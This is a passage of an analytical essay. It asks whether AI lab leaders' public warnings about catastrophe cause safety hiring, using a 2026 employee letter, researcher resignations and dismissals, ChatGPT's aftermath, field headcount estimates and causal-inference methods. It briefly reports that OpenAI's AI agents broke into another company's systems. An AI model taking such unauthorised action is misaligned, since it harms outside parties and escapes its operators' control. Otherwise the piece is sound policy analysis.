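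But employees are more likely to organise where they expect a friendly hearing. In *CEO ideology as an element of the corporate opportunity structure for social activists*, Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick (2014) used political donations to measure how liberal chief executives were, and found that LGBT employee groups were more likely to form under the more liberal ones. A sympathetic leader could therefore be the reason for both the employee group and the company's public stand.

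Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick (2017) applied the same idea to whole workforces in *Red, blue, and purple firms*. They used employees' political donations to compare Fortune 500 companies, and found that those with more liberal staff later did more about corporate social responsibility. The relationship was stronger at companies that depended more on skilled workers. AI labs depend on skilled workers more than almost any other company, so we should expect their employees to have more influence than most. However, the study measured what companies did rather than what their leaders said, and liberal employees may have joined companies that were already moving in a direction they liked.

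### July: an incident and a letter

Several leaders had spoken about the pace of AI before their employees signed anything in 2026. Amodei published a long essay on the dangers in January. In June, Anthropic published research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the company argued the world lacked the tools to pace this process deliberately.

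In mid-July Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led international body that could slow the whole industry if necessary, according to the Chinese technology report *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (Huxiu, 2026). Leaders were also hearing from outsiders. A photograph in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) shows demonstrators marching through San Francisco on 11 July under the slogan "Stop the AI Race".

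On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Huxiu, Altman called it the first safety incident he had felt physically. He expressed this fear a week before the employees' letter appeared.

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, went online on 28 July. The signatories wrote that AI might soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They wanted the US government to help build the means to slow down later. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not want anyone to slow down yet.

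Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter by the end of the day. Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed it, pointed to its June research. OpenAI was more guarded, saying that AI might at some point speed up development so much that the world would need to pace it.

Mark Zuckerberg took the opposite position, although Meta's chief scientist had signed. Huxiu reports that Zuckerberg wrote in a post the same day that preaching AI doom and centralising regulation was the greater danger.

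The two companies endorsed the letter so quickly that their leaders probably knew it was coming, rather than rushing to catch up with their staff. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer were among the first names on the list, and a company rarely writes and approves a statement on such a subject in an afternoon. Employees could still have pushed for the letter in private before then, but the public sequence of events doesn't show that they did.

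### Who signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the list saved that day, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had passed 1,200 by the next day.

Those counts favour large companies, so rates are more useful. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes staff totals that the researcher Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn on the same date: 5,567 at Anthropic, 10,473 at OpenAI and 10,219 at Google DeepMind. Dividing the first-day counts by these totals gives 9.6% for Anthropic, 3.2% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google.

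LinkedIn totals are rough, since anyone can list an employer. The Google rate is the least reliable, because the signatories came from all over Google, including its cloud business, while the staff total seems to cover little beyond DeepMind, so DeepMind's own rate is probably lower. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is more reliable. If we instead use the March estimate of 4,500 OpenAI employees, OpenAI's rate rises to 7.3%, still below Anthropic's.

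Anthropic's staff may have signed more often because more of them were worried. They may also have signed because their chief executive had. Signing alongside him takes little courage, while staff at a lab whose leader disapproved would have had to think harder about it. About 24% of the people who signed in July withheld their names, compared with roughly half of those who signed the letter about military uses, which employees addressed to their own leaders. This difference is only weak evidence that a leader's approval makes staff more willing to sign, because the two letters also had different subjects and drew on different companies.

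The list is also a poor measure of what safety staff in particular wanted, because it includes the leader of Anthropic's pretraining team, the head of its coding product Claude Code, and some of its recruiters and salespeople. If employees did influence their leaders in July, the pressure came from across the workforce, and a lab with a small safety team could have faced the same pressure.

The signatories also disagreed about how urgent the problem was. David Clyde, who worked on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet and just wanted the option of slowing down. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers deliberately chose wording mild enough for both, and left out the full extent of the danger so that more people would sign. The mild wording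 makes it less likely that the letter forced a leader to say anything uncomfortable. Altman and Hassabis had already said they would support a pause under certain conditions.

### From the resignations to the September calls

In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). At the end of the month, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and had just published a detailed report on the July incident. Benton announced the move but didn't explain it at length at the time.

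Jacob Coxon's resignation got far more attention. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, reported on 9 September that millions of people had viewed his posts about it. Coxon had signed the July letter. He had also worked at both companies he was accusing, moving from OpenAI to Anthropic, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He did more than any other employee to put AI risk in the news that month, but he worked on pretraining, not safety. Evan Hubinger, who was on Anthropic's safety staff, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

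Politicians reacted within a day. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Lori Trahan said it was past time for Congress to act.

Coxon's resignation also prompted Benton to say more. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), published on 11 September, he wrote that competition pushed every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that many of his former colleagues were terrified by the systems they were building. He acknowledged that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all spoken out, calling the risk of extinction a global priority. Stronger warnings from them would not have satisfied him, because he wanted the companies to disclose more, meet minimum standards and let outsiders check.

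Four leaders spoke the next day, Saturday 12 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times, all Eastern:

- At 10 a.m. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he also promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic.
- About an hour later Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".
- At 12.30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators.
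- At 7 p.m. Hassabis said that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

Altman had already told Fortune on the Friday that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, because it had too much safety work to do. So he had begun to change course after Coxon resigned but before Amodei's essay appeared.

### Did leaders follow their employees?

Altman is the leader whose statements employees are most likely to have changed. On 28 July, OpenAI said that the world might someday need to pace AI, and on 12 September, Altman said that the world did need to. Between those dates, hundreds of his employees signed the letter and a former employee accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. This sequence is what we would expect if staff had influenced him. But METR also published its report on OpenAI's incident in that period, and OpenAI had slowed Astra a month before Coxon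 resigned.

Amodei's case is weaker evidence that employees change what leaders say. His essay came out days after one of his researchers publicly quit, and it links to the employees' letter and echoes it in its title. But Amodei had signed that letter, and Anthropic had written about pacing in its June research, so the phrase may have come from Anthropic before it appeared in the letter and then in his essay. He had also worked on AI risk since 2016, long before he had any employees.

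Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down, AI's faster progress and the July incident. Neither is pressure from staff, though a leader who had given in to his employees might not admit it. But Berkowitz also thought that the essay wasn't necessarily a direct response to Coxon. It has 3,800 words, a three-step plan and a new commitment to outside evaluators, so Amodei seems unlikely to have started it after the resignation, although he may have hurried to finish it.

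Comparing the labs helps a little. If pressure from staff explained the leaders' statements, leaders with more signatories should have moved further.

| Lab | First-day signatories | Share of staff | Leader before the letter | Leader afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.6% | Amodei warned of catastrophe in January | Signed it; called for a slowdown in September |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.2% | Altman backed a pause if rivals stopped too | Company endorsed it; Altman agreed with Amodei in September |
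| Google DeepMind | 191 (all of Google) | 1.9% or less | Hassabis proposed a body that could slow the industry | Supported Amodei's direction in September |
| Meta | 62 | No comparable staff total | Zuckerberg said little about catastrophe | Objected on the day it appeared |
| xAI | Conspicuously few or none | n/a | Musk signed the 2023 pause letter | Agreed with Amodei within about an hour |

The top four rows fit the idea of staff pressure fairly well, but they fit the leaders' earlier views just as well. Amodei was the most outspoken both before and after the letter, and Zuckerberg the least.

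Musk's support for Amodei is harder to explain by employee pressure. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was the one large lab missing from the list, yet Musk was the first rival to support Amodei, without hundreds of signatures from his own staff. Musk had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, although Berkowitz writes that he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. He also sells Anthropic a lot of data-centre capacity, which may have made agreement easier.

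Zuckerberg is the most useful test because he is the only one of the five who had said little about catastrophe. Sixty-two Meta employees signed, including his chief scientist and his director of alignment and risk, and he publicly disagreed with them. The pressure was weak, since sixty-two people are a tiny part of Meta, but having senior colleagues on the list was not enough to get his public agreement.

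The July incident can explain much of this without any pressure from employees. It frightened staff and leaders at the same time, and would have led both to speak even if neither had influenced the other. It explains the exact date less well, since seven weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the September calls.

Coxon's resignation explains the date better. It alarmed the public and Congress less than two months before the midterm elections, and leaders may have been responding to that alarm rather than to a fear that more staff would quit. Berkowitz suggests that they may have endorsed safety in public because that was the only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. Harsher critics included the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said that Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. If Berkowitz is right, one employee changed what leaders said by alarming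 voters and legislators. The size of the safety team would hardly matter to this kind of influence, since a single person from any team could cause the same alarm.

Employees probably had more influence on when leaders spoke and what words they used than on what leaders believed. Even this conclusion rests mostly on the timing of events.

### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

Leaders can also push back. By 2 October OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026). A week later the company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

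The researchers disagreed. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the July incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The three wrote that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

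OpenAI did not say which information the three had mishandled, so outsiders can't judge who is right. All three had signed the July letter, but that alone can't have been the reason, because more than 300 of their colleagues, including the chief scientist, had signed it too.

Whatever the reason, the dismissals show that a lab's treatment of safety staff can differ greatly from what its leader says. Three weeks earlier, Altman had agreed to pace the frontier and to admit outside evaluators. He didn't withdraw either statement when OpenAI lost three safety researchers, one of them in a dispute over contact with an outside evaluator. The three also feared that the company's messages about their departure had discouraged others from speaking freely. If they were right, employees will have less influence on what OpenAI's leaders say next time, even if just as many are worried.

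### What pressure would look like

Internal messages could show whether Altman or Amodei worried about losing staff in the days after Coxon resigned. If either of them asked how many researchers might follow Coxon, that would be strong evidence that the threat of departures influenced what they said. Messages circulating METR's report would fit better with the explanation that events persuaded them.

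Drafts of Amodei's essay would be especially useful for judging Coxon's influence. If Amodei had already called for a slowdown in an August draft, Coxon can't have caused it. If Amodei requested only the option to slow down in August, as the employees did in their letter, and the call for a slowdown appeared on 10 September, Coxon's resignation becomes a much better explanation. Earlier drafts of the employees' letter could show whether executives softened it before signing.

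Without such documents, we would learn most from a leader who had been silent about risk. If several respected researchers left Meta over safety in a month with no new incident and no pending law, and Zuckerberg then began to warn of catastrophe, there would be few explanations other than their departures.

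## Did the release of ChatGPT raise both at once?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and more capable models, billions in investment, Senate hearings and draft laws followed within about a year. Lab leaders began to talk publicly about extinction, and some of their companies set up new safety teams. Someone who compared late 2022 with late 2023 would see that both had increased, and could easily conclude that the talk led to the hiring.

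A shared event can produce that pattern with no link between the two. Let P be 0 before ChatGPT and 1 afterwards, and suppose that a leader's public warnings (C) and the lab's safety staff (S) depend only on P:

C = c + dP

S = s + bP

Here c and s are the levels of warnings and safety staff before ChatGPT, and d and b are their respective jumps afterward. A before-and-after comparison gives b/d, which looks like the number of people each extra warning brings in. If a leader went from two warnings a year to ten while the safety team grew from 10 to 30, b/d would be 20/8, or 2.5 researchers per warning. But in this example the lab would have hired the same 20 people even if the leader had kept silent.

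### November 2022 to November 2023

| Date | Statements | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | None yet; OpenAI releases ChatGPT | None yet |
| March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause; Musk signs | Musk incorporates X.AI in Nevada |
| April 2023 | – | Google merges DeepMind with its Brain research team |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google (1 May); Altman testifies to the Senate (16 May); Altman, Hassabis and Amodei sign the extinction statement (30 May) | – |
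| July 2023 | OpenAI warns of extinction (5 July); Amodei testifies to the Senate (25 July) | OpenAI announces Superalignment (5 July); Musk unveils xAI (12 July); seven companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House (21 July) |
| September 2023 | – | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| October 2023 | OpenAI writes of "increasingly severe risks" | OpenAI announces its Preparedness team |
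| November 2023 | – | OpenAI's board fires Altman, then takes him back |

The extinction statement is the best of these for comparing leaders, because they all signed the same words. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the one-sentence statement called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Shane Legg, Ilya Sutskever and Daniela Amodei as signatories.

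The statement also required little of those who signed it. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) had asked labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that few people at the leading labs signed that letter.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that the May statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private. ChatGPT's release led those leaders to express more concern publicly, but it didn't necessarily make them believe the risk was greater. Altman had written about the danger in 2015, so his belief alone can't explain why OpenAI announced a large new safety effort in July 2023 rather than several years earlier.

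The right-hand column contains less safety hiring than it seems to. Google's merger was mainly an attempt to move faster. In Google DeepMind's (2023) memo, Hassabis told staff that the new unit would build AI "safely and responsibly", but most of the memo was about speed, talent and products. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. xAI was a new competitor. Anthropic's policy was a set of rules, although the company expected the stricter ones to require intense research and engineering.

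The remaining cases are OpenAI's two teams, Superalignment and Preparedness. Superalignment was meant to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years, partly by building an automated researcher to work on them. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) says that researchers from its existing alignment team and other teams would join, so we can't tell from the team's creation how many people OpenAI hired. Preparedness, led by Aleksander Madry, was meant to test models for catastrophic risks such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

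### What else changed after ChatGPT

More capable models changed some people's minds. Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, had thought that AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. By May 2023 he no longer thought so, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He didn't run a lab, but a chief executive could have changed their mind in the same way.

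Better models also gave safety staff more to do, whatever the chief executive believed. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) describes a six-month study in which Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts tested whether models could help people misuse biology. The models could fill in some of the steps that need specialist knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two or three years. The safety work came before the testimony and supplied its most alarming part, so some of the influence after ChatGPT's release ran from safety work to the leader's beliefs.

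Public attention made it easier for lab leaders to warn about AI risk. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, and a chief executive who shared that view no longer sounded eccentric. Attention also enlarged the pool of potential recruits for safety work. OpenAI told machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch".

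Governments were paying attention too. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reports that two committees of the European Parliament had backed draft AI rules a week before Altman testified in May. The July hearing where Amodei testified was the Senate Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). A leader who testifies at a hearing about AI's dangers will talk about them, and a company that promises the White House to test its models needs people to do the testing.

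The labs connected their new safety work to governments. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* presents the new team alongside the company's White House commitments and its contributions to a British summit on AI safety. Anthropic (2023) said its current safety standards overlapped significantly with the same commitments. But it credited the idea behind its policy to ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tested models, so government pressure was probably not the only reason for the policy.

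By July 2023, Microsoft had also invested some $13 billion in OpenAI (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). A lab with that much money can hire safety researchers without giving up anything else. The investment could encourage warnings too, because the lab has a large investor to impress and, if Serazio is right, warnings advertise a product's power.

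The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 are only partly a rival explanation to the direct path from leaders' beliefs to safety staffing. If GPT-4 frightened a chief executive who then hired more safety staff, the leader's belief still caused the hiring, even though the release prompted that belief. If the company hired testers because it expected a law, the leader's belief had little to do with it. Comparing staffing before and after the releases can't show how much of the hiring happened for each reason.

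### How much did the field grow?

The best figures from before ChatGPT come from *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022), posted two months before the release. McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work such as policy. In September 2025, McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the totals at about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers.

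For the second estimate, McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated each one's full-time staff from its website. The technical list has 70 organisations. McAleese fitted a curve to the results and found that technical staff had grown by 21% a year.

The technical field doubled in three years, but it had been growing quickly since about 2020, before ChatGPT's release. The 2022 model, which used only earlier data, projected 484 technical staff for 2025, and the new list had 620. If the field would have reached 484 without ChatGPT, then 136 of the 320 people added since 2022, or a little over 40%, were above the old trend. Even that figure may be too high, because the second search could have found organisations that the first one missed.

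The number of non-technical staff grew fivefold, and the increase accelerated around 2023. This growth fits better with an effect from ChatGPT's release, especially if the release made regulation seem more likely. But many of these people worked for governments, think tanks and campaign groups, so the growth is weak evidence about hiring at labs.

Much of the technical growth also happened outside the labs. Organisations that started in 2023 or later account for about 240 of the 620 people. The largest is the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50, followed by METR with 31. McAleese's figures for the labs are 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, together about 15% of the total.

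Critics thought the lab figures were far too low, and they were probably right. One reader was surprised by how few people McAleese had counted at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese replied that the estimates were based partly on published research and covered only teams working full-time on technical safety. He accepted that they could be too low because the labs were growing quickly. Zico Kolter's broader count of about 200 for OpenAI is more than 13 times McAleese's. Another critic pointed out that many people do safety research at organisations that don't call themselves safety organisations.

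Another problem is that the dataset has a founding year and a single staff estimate for each organisation, and the curve seems to count each one at its present size from the year it was founded. Google DeepMind would then have had 30 safety researchers in 2010, about six years before it had a safety group. For the same reason, the curve would not show a jump if an existing lab hired many safety researchers in 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

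### Who didn't react

If ChatGPT's release alone had raised leaders' concern about risk and safety staffing, both should have risen at every lab that had to respond to it. Meta had to respond as much as any lab, but none of its leaders had signed the extinction statement when it came out. Yann LeCun, who led its AI research, was the only one of the field's three famous Turing Award winners who hadn't signed. McAleese dates Meta's superintelligence safety team to 2025. CIO Dive reported that nobody from Amazon had signed the statement either.

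xAI is a harder case for the explanation, because its leaders did voice concern. Musk incorporated the company in the same month that he signed the call for a pause, which led Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, to tell Metz and McBride that he looked at this "a little bit askance". Two of xAI's other co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, signed the extinction statement, and Hendrycks, whose centre organised it, advised the company. Yet the event that preceded new safety teams at OpenAI also helped to create a lab that had hardly any safety staff.

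A shared event can still widen existing gaps. Suppose the release of ChatGPT led every lab to triple its safety staff. A lab with 20 safety staff would grow to 60 and a lab with two would grow to six, so the gap between them would rise from 18 to 54. But the release can't explain why the first lab already had ten times as many safety staff. Nor can it explain why xAI, which had plenty of money and was hiring its first staff in 2023, didn't build a larger safety team. To explain these, we have to go back to leaders, founders, funders and employees.

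### What was left of Superalignment

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it and just after its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* that about 25 people remained and that the company told them it would move them to other teams. Some may have continued safety work there.

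The team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised, which was 20% of what the company had secured by mid-2023, spread over four years. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether this meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. But about six sources agreed that the team never got close to 20% under any interpretation, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for more.

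The pledge was also less generous than it sounded, because OpenAI could have kept it in full while the team's share of its computing power shrank every year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It would have owed the team 20 units over four years, or five a year if it spread them evenly. If the company was using 200 units a year by the end of that period, the team's five units would be 2.5% of the total.

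A burst of public attention would explain why OpenAI made an expensive promise and later neglected it. The company got credit for the pledge in July 2023, when senators and journalists were watching, and had to find the chips later, when its product teams wanted them too. However, the team's trouble may have had more to do with an internal fight. Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman got his job back. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power then got worse, and sources also said that only Sutskever had enough influence to get it more. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts can be true, but if the shortage began in July, the fight can't have been its only cause.

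Work on testing current models lasted better. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman said they would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. Preparedness was still among the groups Kolter counted in 2026. Anthropic also kept its scaling policy, though it revised the policy in October 2024 and loosened it in 2026. Governments and customers can use tests on current models, so this is roughly what we would expect if the prospect of regulation had a longer-lasting effect than the initial alarm.

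Altman's public message changed as well. In 2023 he supported licences for the largest models. When he next testified to Congress, in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI down, according to Fortune (2025). Most of the lawmakers were friendly, and the hearing was about beating China. OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment a year before the hearing, while Altman was still promising to keep "elevating" its safety work. His stated concern about risk and the company's safety staffing rose within weeks of each other but didn't fall together, which counts against the idea that one closely follows the other.

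### Comparing changes between labs

Economists often deal with a shared event by comparing changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that after ChatGPT the leader of lab A starts to warn of catastrophe and the leader of lab B doesn't. The effect of the warnings, or of the belief behind them, is then estimated as

(A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

If lab A's safety staff grow from 20 to 45 and lab B's from 10 to 20, the estimated effect of A's leader is 25 − 10 = 15 people. We attribute A's other ten new people to ChatGPT and everything else the two labs had in common. Comparing growth also removes any permanent difference between the labs, such as A's larger team at the start. But we have to assume that A would have grown by ten people, as B did, if its leader had stayed silent.

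Measuring the effect of ChatGPT itself would require a comparison lab that ChatGPT hadn't affected, and there was no such lab. OpenAI built it, Google reorganised to catch up, and Anthropic and Meta were competing for the same researchers and customers. xAI was founded after the release, so it has no earlier staffing to compare with. A drug company would have been much less affected, but there is no reason to think that its safety staff would have grown at the same rate as an AI lab's without ChatGPT.

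If we only want to estimate the leaders' effect on safety staffing, it doesn't matter that ChatGPT's release affected every lab, provided it affected them equally. But that could mean adding the same number of people to each safety team or increasing each team by the same percentage. Suppose one lab's team grows from 20 people to 60 and another's from two to six. The first lab added 36 more people than the second, but both teams tripled. An analyst comparing the number of people added could therefore credit the first lab's leader with 36 safety staff, while an analyst comparing growth rates could credit that leader with none.

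In McAleese's edited 2022 estimates, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had ten safety researchers. By 2025, the estimates were 30 for DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. Hassabis and Altman had signed the same statement about extinction, so their signatures can't explain the gap. But if McAleese had counted OpenAI's researchers just before it dissolved Superalignment, that team alone would have added about 25 people, and most of the gap could have disappeared. There is also only one estimate for each lab from before ChatGPT's release, so we can't check whether the two teams were already growing at the same rate.

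## Why can a comparison of a few labs not separate the explanations?

Even if we knew every lab's safety headcount for every year and exactly how worried its leader was, we couldn't tell from a correlation why the two go together. The correlation would fit equally well if leaders' worry increased safety staffing, if safety staffing increased leaders' worry, or if something else, such as a lab's funders, influenced both. Comparing a thousand labs wouldn't change that, and the half dozen or so at the frontier are too few to establish even the correlation.

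### One correlation, three causes

Let B be how worried a lab's leader is and S the size of its safety staff. We rescale both to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so labs typically lie about one unit from the average. Suppose the correlation between B and S across thousands of labs is 0.6. Each explanation in the table would produce this correlation. In the table, F is the founders' shared worry, and e and u stand for everything else.

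| Explanation | Equations | If somebody makes the leader one standard deviation more worried |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path | S = 0.6B + e | Staffing rises by 0.6 standard deviations |
| Reverse causation | B = 0.6S + e | Staffing stays the same |
| Common cause | B = 0.775F + e and S = 0.775F + u | Staffing stays the same |

With a common cause, the correlation is the product of the two loadings, the numbers that link F to B and F to S. Each loading is √0.6, or about 0.775, so the correlation is 0.6. A chart of the labs could look the same under all three explanations. But if one standard deviation of staffing is 50 people, making a leader one standard deviation more worried would add 30 safety staff if the leader's beliefs directly affect staffing, and none under the other two explanations.

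A mix of the explanations can produce the same correlation. If both the leader and the founders affect staffing, the correlation is the leader's direct effect plus the product of the founders' two loadings. A direct effect of 0.2 with two loadings of 0.632 gives a correlation of 0.6, and so does a direct effect of −0.2 with two loadings of 0.894. With the negative effect, a more worried leader would shrink the safety team, but labs with worried leaders would still have larger teams because the founders' influence outweighs the leader's.

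Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, worked out which causal explanations we can tell apart from data alone. They draw each explanation as a diagram of arrows, and call two diagrams equivalent if each can produce every probability distribution that the other can. With only two variables, the direction of the arrow makes no difference, because

P(B) × P(S | B) = P(S) × P(B | S)

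where P(S | B) is the probability of a given staffing level when the leader has a given level of worry. Suppose 50 of 100 labs have worried leaders, and that 40 of those 50 have large safety teams, compared with 10 of the other 50. We could just as well say that 50 labs have large safety teams, and that 40 of those 50 have worried leaders. These are two descriptions of the same hundred labs.

A third variable can sometimes show which of two variables affects the other. Suppose a leader's worry and the local supply of safety researchers both increase safety staffing but are unrelated to each other. Worry and supply would then be uncorrelated across all labs. But among labs with equally large safety teams, those with less worried leaders would tend to be in places with more researchers, because the larger supply would make up for the lack of worry. We would not expect this pattern if staffing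 instead affected worry or supply.

But that works only because worry and local supply are not directly linked. Verma and Pearl proved that two diagrams are equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and if arrows from two unlinked variables meet at the same places in both. Here, nearly all the factors are linked to one another, because worried founders choose worried leaders, attract worried funders and hire worried friends. If leader, founders, funders, employees and staffing are all linked, 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 diagrams without loops are possible, and all fit the data equally well. The arrow runs from the leader's belief to staffing in 60 of them and from staffing to the leader's belief in the other 60.

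Dates help a little. If we know the founders' worry came before everything else, only 24 diagrams remain, but 12 of them still put the safety team's growth before the leader's worry. Knowing that the leader was worried before the team grew would remove those 12. It would not rule out an unmeasured common cause, such as a frightening result inside the lab that alarmed the leader at once and led the research managers to hire a year later.

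An experiment would separate the explanations. We would give randomly chosen labs a more worried chief executive and count their safety staff a few years later, but the labs' boards are unlikely to agree to this.

### How little six labs can tell us

Suppose we gave up on causes and only wanted to know whether worry and staffing go together. With six labs and a correlation of 0.6, we can estimate the margin of error with the Fisher transformation, which converts a correlation r to a scale on which errors are roughly symmetrical:

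z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = 0.6, this gives z = ½ ln 4, or about 0.693. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of labs, so for six labs it is 1/√3, or 0.577. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

0.693 ± 1.96 × 0.577 = −0.438 to 1.825

Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from about −0.41 to 0.95, so the true relationship could be moderately negative, absent, or almost perfectly positive. We would need about 150 labs to narrow the interval to between about 0.49 and 0.69.

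Researchers often call a correlation statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. UConn's *r Critical Value Table* gives the minimum correlation as 0.88 for five labs and 0.81 for six. A correlation of 0.6 would pass only with twelve labs or more. The Future of Life Institute's safety index covers only nine companies, which would require a correlation of 0.67.

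Even the perfect rank correlation we got earlier by choosing the EA Crux Project's safety shares and dropping xAI fails this test. Four labs can be ranked in 24 ways, so a random order has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the leaders' ranking exactly and the same chance of being its exact reverse, which together is about 8%. The real chance of finding such a pattern by luck is higher, because we tried several sets of figures.

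The comparison needs a margin of error even though it covers all the frontier labs. We wouldn't need one if we only wanted to describe these labs, but we want to know what labs tend to do under worried leaders, and the labs' histories depended a lot on luck. If a few researchers had taken different jobs in 2020, Anthropic might have had a different safety team under the same leader, or might not have existed.

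### More explanations than labs can test

To separate leaders from founders, funders and employees, the standard tool is a regression, which looks for the weights that best predict staffing:

staffing = a + b₁(belief) + b₂(funders) + b₃(founders) + b₄(employees) + b₅(founding date)

Here a is the intercept, or starting level, and each weight b is the number of additional safety staff that goes with one more unit of its factor. The equation has six unknowns, so with six labs the regression can fit every headcount perfectly, provided no factor duplicates the others. It could fit any other six numbers just as well, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the weights are right, and there is no seventh lab to test them on.

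With fewer labs than unknown weights, many sets of weights fit the data. Suppose lab A has 60 more safety staff than lab B, and scores three points higher for its leader's worry about risk and two points higher for its funders' worry. If each point of the leader's worry adds b₁ staff and each point of the funders' worry adds b₂, then 3b₁ + 2b₂ = 60. The leader's worry could add 20 staff per point and the funders' none, or the leader's could add none and the funders' 30. The leader's could also add 30 per point while the funders' reduces staff by 15.

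Lijphart (1971), in *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method*, described this problem as "many variables, small number of cases". He was writing about comparisons of countries, where there are also too few cases. He advised finding more cases, combining variables that reflect much the same thing, and comparing cases that are alike in most respects. Collier (1993), in *The Comparative Method*, also discusses using stronger theory to reduce the number of explanations.

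Merging leaders', founders' and funders' worry into a single score would make the regression easier to estimate, and the score might predict staffing. But we could not separate the leaders' influence from that of the founders and funders, so we could not say whether replacing the chief executive would change staffing.

The influence of leaders is especially hard to separate from that of founders, because all five leaders helped to found the companies they run or, in Hassabis's case, the company that became the core of Google DeepMind. Adding Safe Superintelligence as a sixth lab doesn't help, because its leader, Sutskever, is also a founder. None of these labs has a long-serving chief executive from outside, so adding more labs like these wouldn't show what such a person would do about safety staffing.

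### Why not compare the two most similar labs?

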